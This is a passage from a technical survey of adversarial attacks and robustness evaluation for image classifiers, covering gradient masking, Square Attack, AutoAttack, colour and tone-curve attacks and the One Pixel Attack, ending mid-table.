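- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as in the two examples above. Rounding causes them, and so does numerical error.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the picture or the network at random, so that each computation of the gradient gives a different answer.
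- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a loop. The gradient is then a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 2 to about 10¹⁵.

Gradient masking can also appear without any of these. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports an extreme case in fully differentiable networks. Even the ordinary cross-entropy loss can cause masking. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, every term of the gradient contains a factor close to zero, and the computer may round the result to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a network by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits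 by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made PGD effective again.

Masking also varies in degree. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises earlier tests for giving mostly yes-or-no results, and proposes measures of how misleading a network's gradients are that need little computation.

### Replacing the step that blocks the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no formal proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New gradient attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the designers' limits. Five of the seven kept 5% accuracy or less, one kept 9%, and the partially broken one kept 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences without obfuscated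 gradients, kept 47%.

The main new technique was the backward pass differentiable approximation. A gradient attack runs the network forwards from the picture to the loss, then works backwards from the loss to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of the steps along the way. The technique keeps the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute in the backward pass. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth, so that 0.53 becomes 0.5. The rounding step has a slope of zero, but its output is always close to its input, so the attacker treats the two as equal, which gives a slope of 1. The attacker then computes the network's gradient at the rounded picture and applies it to the unrounded one.

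Each step is then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes worked far worse and failed completely against one defence, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a different model.

For random defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. For defences that run the picture through a loop, they expressed the picture in terms of new variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the picture unchanged. The attacker can then compute the gradient with respect to those variables without differentiating through the loop.

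They also listed signs that a gradient attack is not working properly:

- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

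The second sign is the relevant one for search. An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never outperform a good white-box attack.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks for reading marked ballots, reports an example of the third sign. With a limit of 1, an attacker may replace the whole picture, so robust accuracy should be zero. Yet one network kept 16% accuracy against a gradient attack with many steps. The researchers concluded that the cross-entropy loss was masking the gradient, and began improving their gradient attack.

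### Square Attack, step by step

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradient. The version for an L-infinity limit works as follows.

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour up or down by the full limit, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position, with a side length taken from a fixed schedule.
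3. For each colour, choose up or down at random, and set every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus the full limit.
4. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 2 until the margin is negative, which means that the label is wrong, or until the budget runs out.

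Square Attack keeps every pixel value at one end of its allowed range, apart from the usual clipping. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful L-infinity perturbations usually take this form, and it leaves the search two options per value instead of a continuous range.

The schedule makes large changes first and fine adjustments later. With a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet picture, the square starts at 5% of the picture's area and halves in area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the square's side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

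Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer of such a network slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, over the picture. Each filter responds to the pixels under it, so a change can have the most effect when it covers the filter's whole window. If the attacker changes 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete 3 by 3 windows, a 3 by 12 strip contains 10, and scattered pixels may contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the nearest thing to one always contains the most complete windows. The proof covers only an upper limit on the first layer's response, so it explains the choice of squares but doesn't guarantee that the attack will work.

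Experiments in the Square Attack paper support the choice of squares. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a limit of 0.05, changing one part of the method at a time. The full method needed 73 queries on average. Random rectangles needed 93, and the same number of pixels scattered at random needed 339. Scattered pixels that each moved up or down independently needed 401. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the full method's average to 91. All of these versions succeeded on every picture, so the shape of the proposals mainly made the search faster.

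The squares in Square Attack overlap and overwrite one another, so they can combine into almost any pattern within the L-infinity limit. Square Attack and PGD therefore search essentially the same set of perturbations, and a tester can compare their results directly.

### Queries compared with evolutionary attacks

Square Attack keeps one candidate instead of a population and does not select parents or cross them over, so it is not a genetic algorithm. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with two attacks by Meunier and colleagues that evolve the values of a fixed grid of tiles. One uses the full version of CMA-ES, the evolution strategy behind several label-only attacks, and the other uses a simplified version. For untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, Square Attack needed 197 queries on average, full CMA-ES 630 and simplified CMA-ES 424. On ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 73 queries,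 full CMA-ES 270 and simplified CMA-ES 417. The simplified version had a slightly lower median than Square Attack on Inception-v3, at 20 queries against 24, but it failed on 2.3% of the pictures, compared with 0.3% for Square Attack.

Nobody ran GenAttack in the same test. The nearest comparison is between targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 0.05 and random target labels. Square Attack needed a median of 2,859 queries, and Alzantot and colleagues reported 11,081 for GenAttack. The ratio of about four to one is rough because the pictures and budgets differed. In the shared targeted test, the full CMA-ES version needed a median of 4,692 queries, and neither it nor Square Attack failed on any picture.

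These results favour random search with well-chosen proposals over population-based search, at least for noise that may cover the whole picture. Under an L2 limit, however, the targeted Square Attack failed on 33.5% of the pictures, more than either of its two rivals. *RobustBlack* (2024) also reports that Square Attack's performance varies considerably between network architectures and datasets.

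### Four attacks on every image

Croce and Hein combined Square Attack with three gradient attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each model. Two of the gradient attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. APGD starts with a step size of twice the maximum allowed perturbation. At preset iterations, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

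One APGD run uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on the difference of logits ratio, which avoids the rounding problem:

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 10, 7 and 2 and a correct label, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 still gives −3/8, so very confident outputs can't flatten the loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss against nine wrong classes in turn. The third gradient attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack runs last, with 5,000 queries per picture.

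Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. In all but one case it found a lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of seven of these models under each attack. The perturbation limit is 0.3 for MNIST and about 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Unaltered pictures | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
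|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Jang and colleagues, MNIST | 98.47 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 91.51 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |
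| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

Search most clearly outperforms gradient attacks on k-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues which keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about much as in the jagged example. FAB did not fool the classifier on any picture. The best gradient attack left 32% of the pictures correctly labelled, while Square Attack left 20%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell further, to 8% on a sample of 500 pictures.

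Square Attack also did best on handwritten digits, with the lowest robust accuracy on eight of the nine MNIST models and a tie for the lowest on the ninth. Gradient-based attacks can still work there, though. On Mądry and colleagues' digit network, Andriushchenko and colleagues used Square Attack with 50 restarts to reduce robust accuracy to 88.25%. The best result from other researchers, who had mostly used white-box attacks with no limit on computing time, was 88.13%.

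On adversarially trained networks for small photographs, the search usually adds very little. The Carmon network's accuracy was 59.54% under the logit-ratio attack alone and 59.53% under all four attacks, a difference of one picture in the 10,000-picture test set. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the other three attacks added 24 misclassified pictures.

### Counting image by image

The last column of the table is lower than any single attack's figure because the attacks break different pictures. Suppose a model labels all 100 test pictures correctly. Gradient attacks break 40 of them and a search breaks 35, and 32 pictures are in both groups. Together they break 40 + 35 − 32 = 43 pictures, so robust accuracy is 57%. The search adds three failures, although it is the weaker attack and misses eight pictures that the gradient attacks break.

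A tester who looked only at the two totals would report the lower robust accuracy, 60%, and might drop the search as useless. To get the correct figure, the tester needs a list of which pictures each attack broke. With that list, the tester can also run the search on only the 60 pictures that survived the gradient attacks. At 5,000 queries per picture, that takes at most 300,000 queries instead of 500,000.

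Against k-winners-take-all, Square Attack left 20.44% of the test pictures correctly classified, and all four attacks together left 18.50%. The gradient attacks therefore broke a further 1.94% of the test pictures, which the search had missed. Gradient attacks can still find some errors when the gradients are poor, and the tester should keep those errors too.

Attacks on randomised models need repeated runs of the model, as with GenAttack. For Square Attack, Croce and Hein averaged the scores over 20 runs before accepting a change, and they measured the final accuracy five times.

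### RobustBench and networks bred for robustness

AutoAttack became the standard test on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counted more than 120 models on the leaderboard, each listed with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known accuracy under any attack. The leaderboard includes the second figure because a specialised attack may succeed on images where AutoAttack fails.

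Six years on, RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *VanillaBench* criticises it for listing only robust models, so that readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy a model gave up to become robust. It adds ordinary networks for comparison and finds that the accuracy gap has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

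*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) also uses evolution, but for defence. It evolves the layers and connections of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trains each candidate without adversarial examples. The fitness combines accuracy on unaltered pictures with accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method. After longer training, the best network correctly labelled 93% of the unaltered pictures and 47% of those altered by the single-step attack.

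That 47% is weak evidence of robustness. Valentim and colleagues say they avoided stronger attacks during the search because these would probably have reduced every candidate's accuracy to near zero, leaving too little difference between candidates for selection to work. The network reached about 40% under AutoAttack only after adversarial training, which also makes ordinary architectures more robust. Showing that the evolved architecture contributed to that 40% would require giving a conventional network the same adversarial training and comparing the two.

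The search also exposed a loophole in its fitness function. Adversarial accuracy counted only pictures that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. A network that labels every picture "cat" keeps a perfect score, because only the cat pictures count and no perturbation changes their label. Valentim and colleagues had to add a check that penalises networks giving nearly all pictures the same label.

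### Does an adapted attack make search unnecessary?

One could argue that a model's owner doesn't need black-box search to test it, because the owner can repair a misleading gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did, and then has a stronger attack than any search. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give this argument considerable support in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they attacked, although the designers had already tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks (attacks built for the defence in question). They stayed as close as they could to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, but in some cases they found that a black-box attack could optimise a loss that was difficult to differentiate.

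The more recent defence "ensemble everything everywhere" also supports the argument. It shows a network noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers with a rule called CrossMax. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack and pointed out that following its gradients produced recognisable features of the target class, which suggested that the gradients were sound. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, using 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and a limit of 8/255. Accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version and showed the resulting pictures to the real model, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the random noise reduced it to 27.5%,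 and using more steps and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%.

A practical weakness of adaptive attacks is that somebody has to suspect that something is wrong and work out what. Tramèr and colleagues stress that this work "cannot be automated". Square Attack runs unchanged on any model that returns scores, and if it breaks pictures that PGD could not, the tester knows that the gradients are misleading. GenAttack's success against rounding and JPEG compression also reveals misleading gradients, but it takes more queries.

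Croce and Hein's results show how well this warning would have worked. Their main comparison includes 28 CIFAR-10 networks tested under an L-infinity limit. On eight of these, APGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy more than 20 points higher than all four attacks combined. Square Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD on six of the eight, so a tester using only those two attacks would have noticed the problem. It also did so on one network where APGD's overestimate was about 14 points, and on none where the overestimate was small. On the other two of the eight, including the Kim and Wang network in the table, Square Attack did even worse than APGD and would have given no warning.

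On six of the seven networks where the warning appeared, all but k-winners-take-all, changing the loss was enough to make the gradient attack beat Square Attack. Square Attack was therefore more useful for showing that the gradient attack needed repair than for finding adversarial examples.

Square Attack was also no help in spotting the problem with "ensemble everything everywhere". AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, fooled the model on fewer pictures than plain PGD did. Two other checks did reveal the problem. A plot of the loss around a picture showed sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when Zhang and colleagues switched off the defence's randomness. They also ran a test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, which retrains the last layer so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The defence designers' original attack found that example in only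 60% of cases, so its failures on the real model were weak evidence of robustness.

A faulty attack can also make a classifier look less robust than it is. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated its results because a bug let the perturbations grow to ten times the allowed size. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered pictures and use a separate program to check them against the original data. Anyone who pools results from several attacks needs such a check, because one attack that breaks the limit is enough to make the combined robust accuracy too low.

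## Increasing curves: ShapeAttack and changes of tone and colour

GenAttack and Square Attack limit how far each pixel value may move. *ShapeAttack*, a genetic algorithm by the AI researcher Kellin Pelrine, instead searches for adversarial functions with a required form, such as functions that always increase. Pelrine describes using it to test macroeconomic models, but the same rule applies to photographs, where an increasing function can describe a change of exposure.

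### Functions with a required form

ShapeAttack treats the model as a black box, so it needs only queries and no gradients. Pelrine notes that it runs much faster if several computers or processors evaluate candidates in parallel, which is easy to arrange because the candidates in a generation don't depend on one another. The code comes with a real business cycle model, an economic model that explains booms and recessions mainly by changes in productivity.

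Such models usually contain a utility function, which gives the benefit a household gets from each level of consumption. Economists don't know its exact form, but they usually assume it is increasing, so more consumption is always better, and concave, so each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before. A tester can look for another function that meets both conditions but leads the model to a very different conclusion. If one exists, the conclusion depends on the function's exact form, which the economist had little reason to choose. The model assigns no labels, so the fitness would measure how much its output changes.

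Suppose that consumption of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units gives utilities of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10. The gaps are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are all positive and keep shrinking, so the function is increasing and concave. If the third value drops from 7 to 6, the gaps become 4, 2, 3 and 1. The function still increases but is no longer concave. For equally spaced values $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the two conditions are

$$c_{i+1} - c_i \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_{i+2} - 2c_{i+1} + c_i \le 0$$

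Averaging two functions preserves both inequalities, so the functions that are both increasing and concave form a convex set, as the increasing functions do.

### A tone curve at five points

Five points joined by straight lines can describe a simple tone curve. They give the new brightness for old values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the ends stay at 0 and 1, a concave curve lies on or above the diagonal, so it never darkens any part of the picture. Editors often use a curve like this to lighten the shadows in a dark photograph.

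Two parents in a genetic algorithm might be the increasing curves (0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 1), which darkens the shadows, and (0, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 1), which lightens them. GenAttack's crossover can combine them into (0, 0.40, 0.30, 0.80, 1), which decreases from the second point to the third. Each of the three inner values can come from either parent, so there are eight possible children, and two of them have this decrease. Averaging the parents instead gives (0, 0.25, 0.425, 0.725, 1), which is increasing.

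Isotonic regression repairs the faulty child by finding the nearest curve that never falls, measured by the sum of the squared changes. It replaces 0.40 and 0.30 with their average, giving (0, 0.35, 0.35, 0.80, 1). If an average is below the value before it, the method adds that value to the average too, and repeats this until nothing falls. Sorting the values also repairs this child, giving (0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 1), but it changes each of the two values by 0.10 instead of 0.05. However, isotonic regression creates level stretches. Every pixel between 0.25 and 0.5 now has a brightness of 0.35, so any detail in that range disappears. A tester who wants to keep the detail must require a small minimum rise between points.

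The search can also encode each curve by its increments, which are (0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20) for the first parent and (0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.35) for the second. A child might take its first increment from the second parent and the rest from the first, giving (0.40, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20). These sum to 1.30, so the search divides each by 1.30 and computes the running total, starting from 0. The resulting curve is about (0, 0.31, 0.46, 0.85, 1), which is increasing and needs no repair. If the curve must also be concave, the search can sort the increments from largest to smallest.

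### Gradients can follow the same rule

Isotonic regression also provides the projection step for PGD. Suppose PGD starts from the average curve above, and the gradient of the loss is positive at the second and fourth points and negative at the third. A step of 0.1 gives (0, 0.35, 0.325, 0.825, 1), which falls slightly between the second and third points. Isotonic regression replaces those two values with their average, giving (0, 0.3375, 0.3375, 0.825, 1), and PGD continues from there.

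The gradient with respect to every point on the curve takes little extra work to compute, since it needs only a single backward pass through the network. A pixel with an old brightness of 0.30 lies a fifth of the way from 0.25 to 0.5, so its new brightness is 0.8 times the height of the second point plus 0.2 times the height of the third. Raising the second point by a small amount therefore raises this pixel's brightness by 0.8 times that amount. To find the effect of a point on the loss, the attacker multiplies each pixel's gradient by its weight for that point and adds up the results over the whole picture.

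The requirement that the curve rise therefore gives genetic search no advantage over PGD. Genetic search becomes useful when the tester can't see inside the model, or when the software that applies the curve has no usable gradient. Even then, the tester can instead estimate the gradient by central differences. This takes six queries for three inner points, compared with about 300,000 for all the pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour picture. The steps need to be large enough to change the picture after rounding. In a picture with 256 brightness levels, moving a point on the curve by 0.001, about a quarter of a level, leaves most pixels unchanged, so the estimate depends on the few that happen to round differently. Moving the point by 0.02, about five levels, changes most of the pixels that depend on that point.

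### What rising curves do to ImageNet classifiers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, tested tone curves with a gradient attack, the Adversarial Lightness Attack. It separates a picture's lightness from its colour and changes only the lightness, using a curve with $T = 64$ straight pieces. The attacker controls the slopes $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$. For a lightness $x$ in piece $t$, the new lightness is

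$$F(x) = \frac{T}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \theta_i} \left( \theta_t \Big(x - \frac{t-1}{T}\Big) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \frac{\theta_i}{T} \right)$$

The sum inside the brackets is the total of the increments of all earlier pieces, and the fraction in front rescales the curve to end at 1. This is the encoding by increments from the five-point example, and positive slopes always give a rising curve. The attack takes 100 gradient steps.

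Huang and colleagues ran several versions on 3,000 ImageNet pictures, three from each class. The table gives the success rates on ResNet-50 and the average LPIPS score of the altered pictures. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people, and lower scores mean they look more alike.

| Version of the attack | Success rate | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 84.33% | 0.072 |
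| Rising curve, no lightness outside the original picture's range | 73.69% | 0.041 |
| Rising curve, random starting slopes | 85.56% | 0.097 |
| Curve may fall | 94.24% | 0.080 |
| Curve may fall, random starting slopes | 99.04% | 0.195 |
| Curve may fall, random starting slopes, limited range and a penalty on nearly level pieces | 97.53% | 0.124 |

A rising curve fooled ResNet-50 on more than four-fifths of the pictures, even though it changes all pixels of the same lightness in the same way. Allowing the curve to fall raised the success rate by about ten percentage points. Huang and colleagues justify allowing this on the grounds that real lighting can reverse which of two areas is lighter. This is a weak argument for a single curve, because moving a lamp brightens one part of a scene, whereas a falling curve swaps lighter and darker tones across the whole picture, as in a photographic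 negative.

The rule also permits very unnatural pictures. A curve could stay close to 0 for most of its length and then climb steeply at the end, leaving the picture almost black. Huang and colleagues found that their basic rising curve gave poor image quality, and keeping the lightness within its original range lowered the success rate to 73.69%. A tester could instead limit the slopes, for example by keeping each increment between half and twice its usual size. These limits also define a convex set, so PGD can handle them too.

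When limited to rising curves, the gradient attack failed on about 16% of the pictures. Starting from random slopes reduced the failure rate by only about one percentage point, so the starting point was probably not the main obstacle. Huang and colleagues did not run a genetic search over the same curves, which would have shown whether the gradient attack had missed many adversarial examples. They did compare it with *ColorFool*, which searches for colour changes without gradients and succeeded on 90.64% of the pictures. But *ColorFool* allows different changes, so its success rate is weak evidence about which kind of search works better.

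Huang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect with real lamps. They photographed 50 objects, computed a 16-piece adversarial lightness curve for each, rearranged the lighting to resemble the altered picture and took a new photograph. The new photographs fooled the classifier in 80% of cases. Huang and colleagues give no figure for the same objects under arbitrary new lighting, so it is unclear how much of the 80% depended on the attack.

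### From tone to colour

Separate curves for red, green and blue can change colours as well as brightness. In *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used gradient descent to optimise a colour filter made of such curves. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes the filter as piecewise linear, with one parameter for each of its $K$ pieces. Each parameter starts at $1/K$, which leaves the picture unchanged, and a penalty keeps it near that value. The penalty discourages extreme curves but does not by itself guarantee that the curves increase.

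When Huang and colleagues ran the attack against ResNet-50, it succeeded on 96.80% of the pictures. Its average LPIPS score was 0.297, more than twice that of the final version of their own attack. They mention that its results included purple rivers and green skies. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (2020), Zhao and colleagues stress that a single continuous function controls the whole change. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* takes a similar approach. For example, the attacker may turn all red pixels light red at once but may not alter them individually.

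Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, allowed far fewer choices. They described each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (the highest of its red, green and blue levels). Their attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. With clipping at 0 and 1, the new saturation never decreases as the original saturation increases. A rising curve doesn't apply to hue, because the colour wheel has no lowest or highest point.

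The attack drew a hue shift and a saturation shift at random, up to 1,000 times per picture, and stopped as soon as the label changed. The hue shift could take any value from the first draw. The range for the saturation shift started at zero and widened steadily with each draw, so the search tried small shifts first. The attack uses only the label and does not use failed draws to guide later ones, so it is even simpler than Square Attack's random search.

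| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy after the colour-shift attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted pictures | 89.9% | 69.1% |

(Hosseini and Poovendran give 8.6% for the second network in their introduction but 8.4% in their results.)

This simple method works because it has only two numbers to search over, the shifts in hue and saturation. A grid of 32 hue shifts by 32 saturation shifts would cover the space fairly densely with 1,024 queries. If 1% of all shifts fool the model, the chance that 1,000 uniform random draws miss all of them is about 1 in 23,000. A genetic algorithm could use fewer queries, but it would be unlikely to find many more failures. Hosseini and Poovendran ran no gradient attack on the two shifts.

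The low accuracy figures are for the worst of up to 1,000 shifts, not a typical one. The first draw, which changes only the hue, fooled VGG16 on a little over 14% of the pictures. A service that receives photographs whose colours are off by accident should therefore expect far fewer errors than the 5.7% accuracy suggests.

AutoAttack had left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of about 44%. Random colour shifts caused more errors because they are not subject to the L-infinity limit of about 0.03. Turning a pure red pixel green, for example, changes two of its values by the full range from 0 to 1. The comparison shows that robustness to small changes doesn't carry over to large changes of colour, but it doesn't show that random draws are a stronger search method than PGD.

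### One recipe of photo filters

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, used a genetic algorithm to find one combination of photo filters that fools a classifier on many pictures. They imitated five Instagram filters (Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark), which change properties such as contrast, saturation and exposure. Each filter has an intensity and a strength $s$, and the output is $(1-s)$ times the original picture plus $s$ times the filtered one.

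An outer genetic algorithm chooses the filters and their order. An inner search then sets their parameters, using another genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy or a simple tournament between the current settings and a random alternative. The attack aims both to change as many labels as possible and to avoid detection by feature squeezing. This defence compares the classifier's output for a picture with its output for a simplified copy, and flags the picture if the two differ too much. Selection favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both aims.

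Baia and colleagues evolved the recipe on 200 CIFAR-10 pictures and tested it on the other 9,800 in the test set. The recipe changed the label of 63.8% of these with the inner genetic algorithm, 63.7% with the evolution strategy and 56.3% with the tournament. Feature squeezing flagged only 3% to 5% of the pictures that fooled the classifier, whereas its designers had reported detecting 84.5% of adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures from earlier attacks. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the picture, which removes fine noise but presumably does little to a change of exposure.

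The results do not show that this problem needed a genetic algorithm. In the final tests the recipe used all five filters exactly once, so the outer search chose only their order. There are 120 possible orders, few enough to try them all. The ten parameters are continuous, and a tester could probably rewrite most of the filters in differentiable form, then run a gradient attack for each order. Baia and colleagues did not run such an attack. The inner genetic algorithm also tried more settings than the tournament, so its lead of 7.5 percentage points may be partly due to the extra queries.

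### When colour decides the label

Colour changes test a classifier's robustness only if the correct label stays the same. Hosseini and Poovendran argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape. This assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, since a blue frog is still a frog. It fails when the label depends on colour. Shifting the hue of a red traffic light by a third of the colour wheel makes it green, so a classifier that then answers "green" is correct.

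Training on colour-shifted pictures raises the same problem. It increased VGG16's accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 69.1%, but reduced its accuracy on unaltered pictures by almost four percentage points. A network trained to ignore hue would be unable to tell a red traffic light from a green one by colour, however well it did in the colour-shift test.

A rising lightness curve is safer because it doesn't change hue and preserves the order of light and dark. It can still affect some labels. ImageNet has separate classes for timber wolves and white wolves, and a curve that darkens light tones could make a white wolf look grey. If the picture includes snow, the curve darkens the snow too, so people can still see that the wolf is almost as light as its surroundings. In a close-up of the fur, they have nothing to compare it with.

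Some attacks restrict colours according to what the picture shows. *ColorFool* (2020) keeps lightness fixed and divides the picture into regions. It limits regions such as skin or sky to a natural range of colours and recolours the rest freely. This depends on dividing the picture correctly, and Huang and colleagues point out that a sea split into two regions can end up in two colours. Keeping colours natural also doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct, because a traffic light can naturally be red or green.

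In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for an altered picture. People must give it the same label as the original, and they must not rate it as noticeably more modified than real pictures. In a study with 346 participants, three colour attacks failed the second condition. This undermines claims that such attacks go unnoticed, and Fazlija and colleagues add that Hosseini and Poovendran had not evaluated image quality. For a robustness test, however, the first condition matters more, because a classifier that no longer recognises a truck under a strong yellow tint has made an error even if the tint is obvious to people.

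A tester can build the first condition into the search by giving each class its own range of colours. Lemons would have to stay yellow, while trucks could take any hue. Both a genetic algorithm and PGD can enforce a single range by clipping, but some classes need more than one. Grapes may be green or purple, but not the bright blue-green that can lie halfway between them on the colour wheel, so their set of allowed hues is not convex. Averaging a green parent with a purple one can then produce an invalid child, and PGD's small steps cannot cross the gap. The tester can instead run PGD once in each range.

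## Differential evolution: one-pixel changes and a comparison with estimated gradients

If the attacker may change only one pixel, the allowed set splits into one piece for each pixel, far more than the two hue ranges for grapes. A 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has about 50,000. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched such sets with differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones.

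### A position and a colour

Each candidate in the One Pixel Attack consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new red, green and blue levels. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and creates 400 children per generation with the rule $a + F(b - c)$, where $F$ is 0.5, without crossover. Each child replaces the parent at the same index in the population only if the child is fitter. For a targeted attack, the fitness is the probability of the target label. The search runs for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries.

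Suppose the attack draws these three candidates:

- $a$ = (10, 20, 200, 40, 90)
- $b$ = (14, 8, 250, 100, 30)
- $c$ = (6, 12, 50, 60, 110)

Half of $b - c$ is (4, −2, 100, 20, −40), and adding this to $a$ gives (14, 18, 300, 60, 50). Colour levels stop at 255, so the child changes the pixel at (14, 18) to the colour (255, 60, 50), a bright red. If the classifier gives the target label a probability of 0.3 with the child's change and 0.2 with the parent's, the child replaces the parent.

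The published formula has $b + c$ instead of $b - c$. This is almost certainly a misprint, because $a + 0.5(b + c)$ would double the average position in every generation and soon place most children outside the image.

Once most of the candidates are on the same pixel, the position components of $b - c$ are zero and the search adjusts only the colour. This finds one error efficiently but leaves the image's other weak pixels undiscovered.

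### How often one pixel is enough

Su and colleagues are best known for a result on a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, where altering one pixel changed the label of 68% of the pictures, averaged over three networks. They later repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 test set and got much lower figures.

| Network | Success, Kaggle version | Success, original test set | Average queries, Kaggle version |
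|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 22.60% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% | 12,400 |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | 20,000 |

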